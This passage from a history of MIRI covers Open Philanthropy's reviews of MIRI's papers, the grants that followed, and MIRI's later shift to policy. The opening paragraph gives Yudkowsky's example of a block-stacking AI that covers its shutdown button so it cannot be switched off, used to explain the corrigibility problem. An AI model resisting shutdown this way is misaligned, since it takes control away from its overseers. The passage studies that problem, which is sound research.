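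Near the end, Yudkowsky posed the problem of designing an agent with a shutdown button that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt at first thought known techniques might be enough, since any program can check a switch every thousand steps. Yudkowsky answered that an AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would put its hand in front of the button, because it cannot add blocks once it is off. Steinhardt then saw the difficulty, but thought other problems had to come first. He was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what somebody wants. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong later wrote up the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*, which they presented at another AAAI workshop in 2015.

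Karnofsky had hoped to discuss whether MIRI's research agenda was any good, but the group spent most of its time on other questions.

### Five papers under review

Open Philanthropy took up that question in 2016, while considering a grant. Its staff asked MIRI for its best work from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer employees, so the review did not cover the papers of 2013. The staff sent the written work to outside academics and to four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher.

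| Work | Who assessed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) | Two advisers, one outsider | Technically impressive, according to its reviewer |
| *Optimal Predictors* (2015 draft) | Two advisers, two outsiders | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* (2016) | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
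| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, at a presentation | No outside review |

The outside reviewers were computer science professors and one graduate student, and Open Philanthropy kept their names secret. Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone involved except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

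The paper that did best continued the work on tiling. By assuming some powerful extra axioms, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got a program that checks mathematical proofs to accept conclusions of the form "if this has a proof, it is true". The paper's reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done this work. The paper had already passed peer review at a conference on theorem proving.

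The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This was a harsh judgement, because several people had shared the work, and it matched the old worry about self-taught researchers.

Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk, though some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning, the modern form of neural networks. That scenario now looks much more likely than it did then, since the leading systems of 2026 all use deep learning.

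Steinhardt and Amodei had doubted MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano had helped to prove its best-known theorem and Dewey had been one of its research associates, so none of them was a neutral judge. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy wondered whether that was because he had thought about the subject longest, and his old ties to MIRI could also explain some of his optimism. The outside reviewers had less of a stake, but they could assess only the mathematics, not whether it would make AI safer.

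MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had no time for long discussions with its staff. If so, their poor ratings are weak evidence. But the explanation is awkward for MIRI, which had spent three years choosing problems that outsiders could easily understand.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 for one year. According to MIRI (2016), this was the largest grant it had ever received. Open Philanthropy had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it. Karnofsky was one of the three people who made the decision. In 2012, he had thought that withholding money from the institute would probably do more good than donating.

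Most of the reasons for the grant had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had written in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisers generally agreed that this deserved some support. It had inspired other useful researchers, and its pessimism made it likely to notice problems that other groups missed. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also had serious complaints. It believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it, much as multifoliaterose had warned in 2010. Only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience with machine learning.

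A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced an increased grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's by then finished paper on logical induction, written by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Nobody of that standing who cared about AI safety had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

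One favourable reader is a narrow basis for such an increase, and Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally give a laboratory so much on the strength of a single review. Most of the advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. But the new review did not contradict the earlier ones, because no outside reviewer had seen logical induction in 2016, and the review made Open Philanthropy more confident that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the advice of a committee that supported effective altruist groups.

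### MIRI's later view

MIRI became less optimistic than its funders. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default, which again made its work hard to judge because outsiders could not read it. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on the newer line of research its leaders had been most excited about, and said they were looking for something more promising.

By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. A footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) gives their view that humanity should not attempt to align AI "at its current level of cognitive ability", but should first find ways to make people more intelligent and leave the problem to these cleverer successors. MIRI, which had given up outreach for mathematics in 2013, now put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. That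 year it stopped supporting the team that had continued its mathematical agenda. Since then it has mainly argued for an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI, and studied how governments could enforce one.

Soares and Yudkowsky think the problem is too hard for anyone now alive, including the academics Karnofsky wanted to recruit. Their conclusion fits his 2013 remark that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, but it is not an admission that the critics were right about the staff.

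A few people still work on tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that the proof-based approach met serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities can escape the theorem, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling problem, says that nobody is funding the project and asks readers to support it on Patreon.
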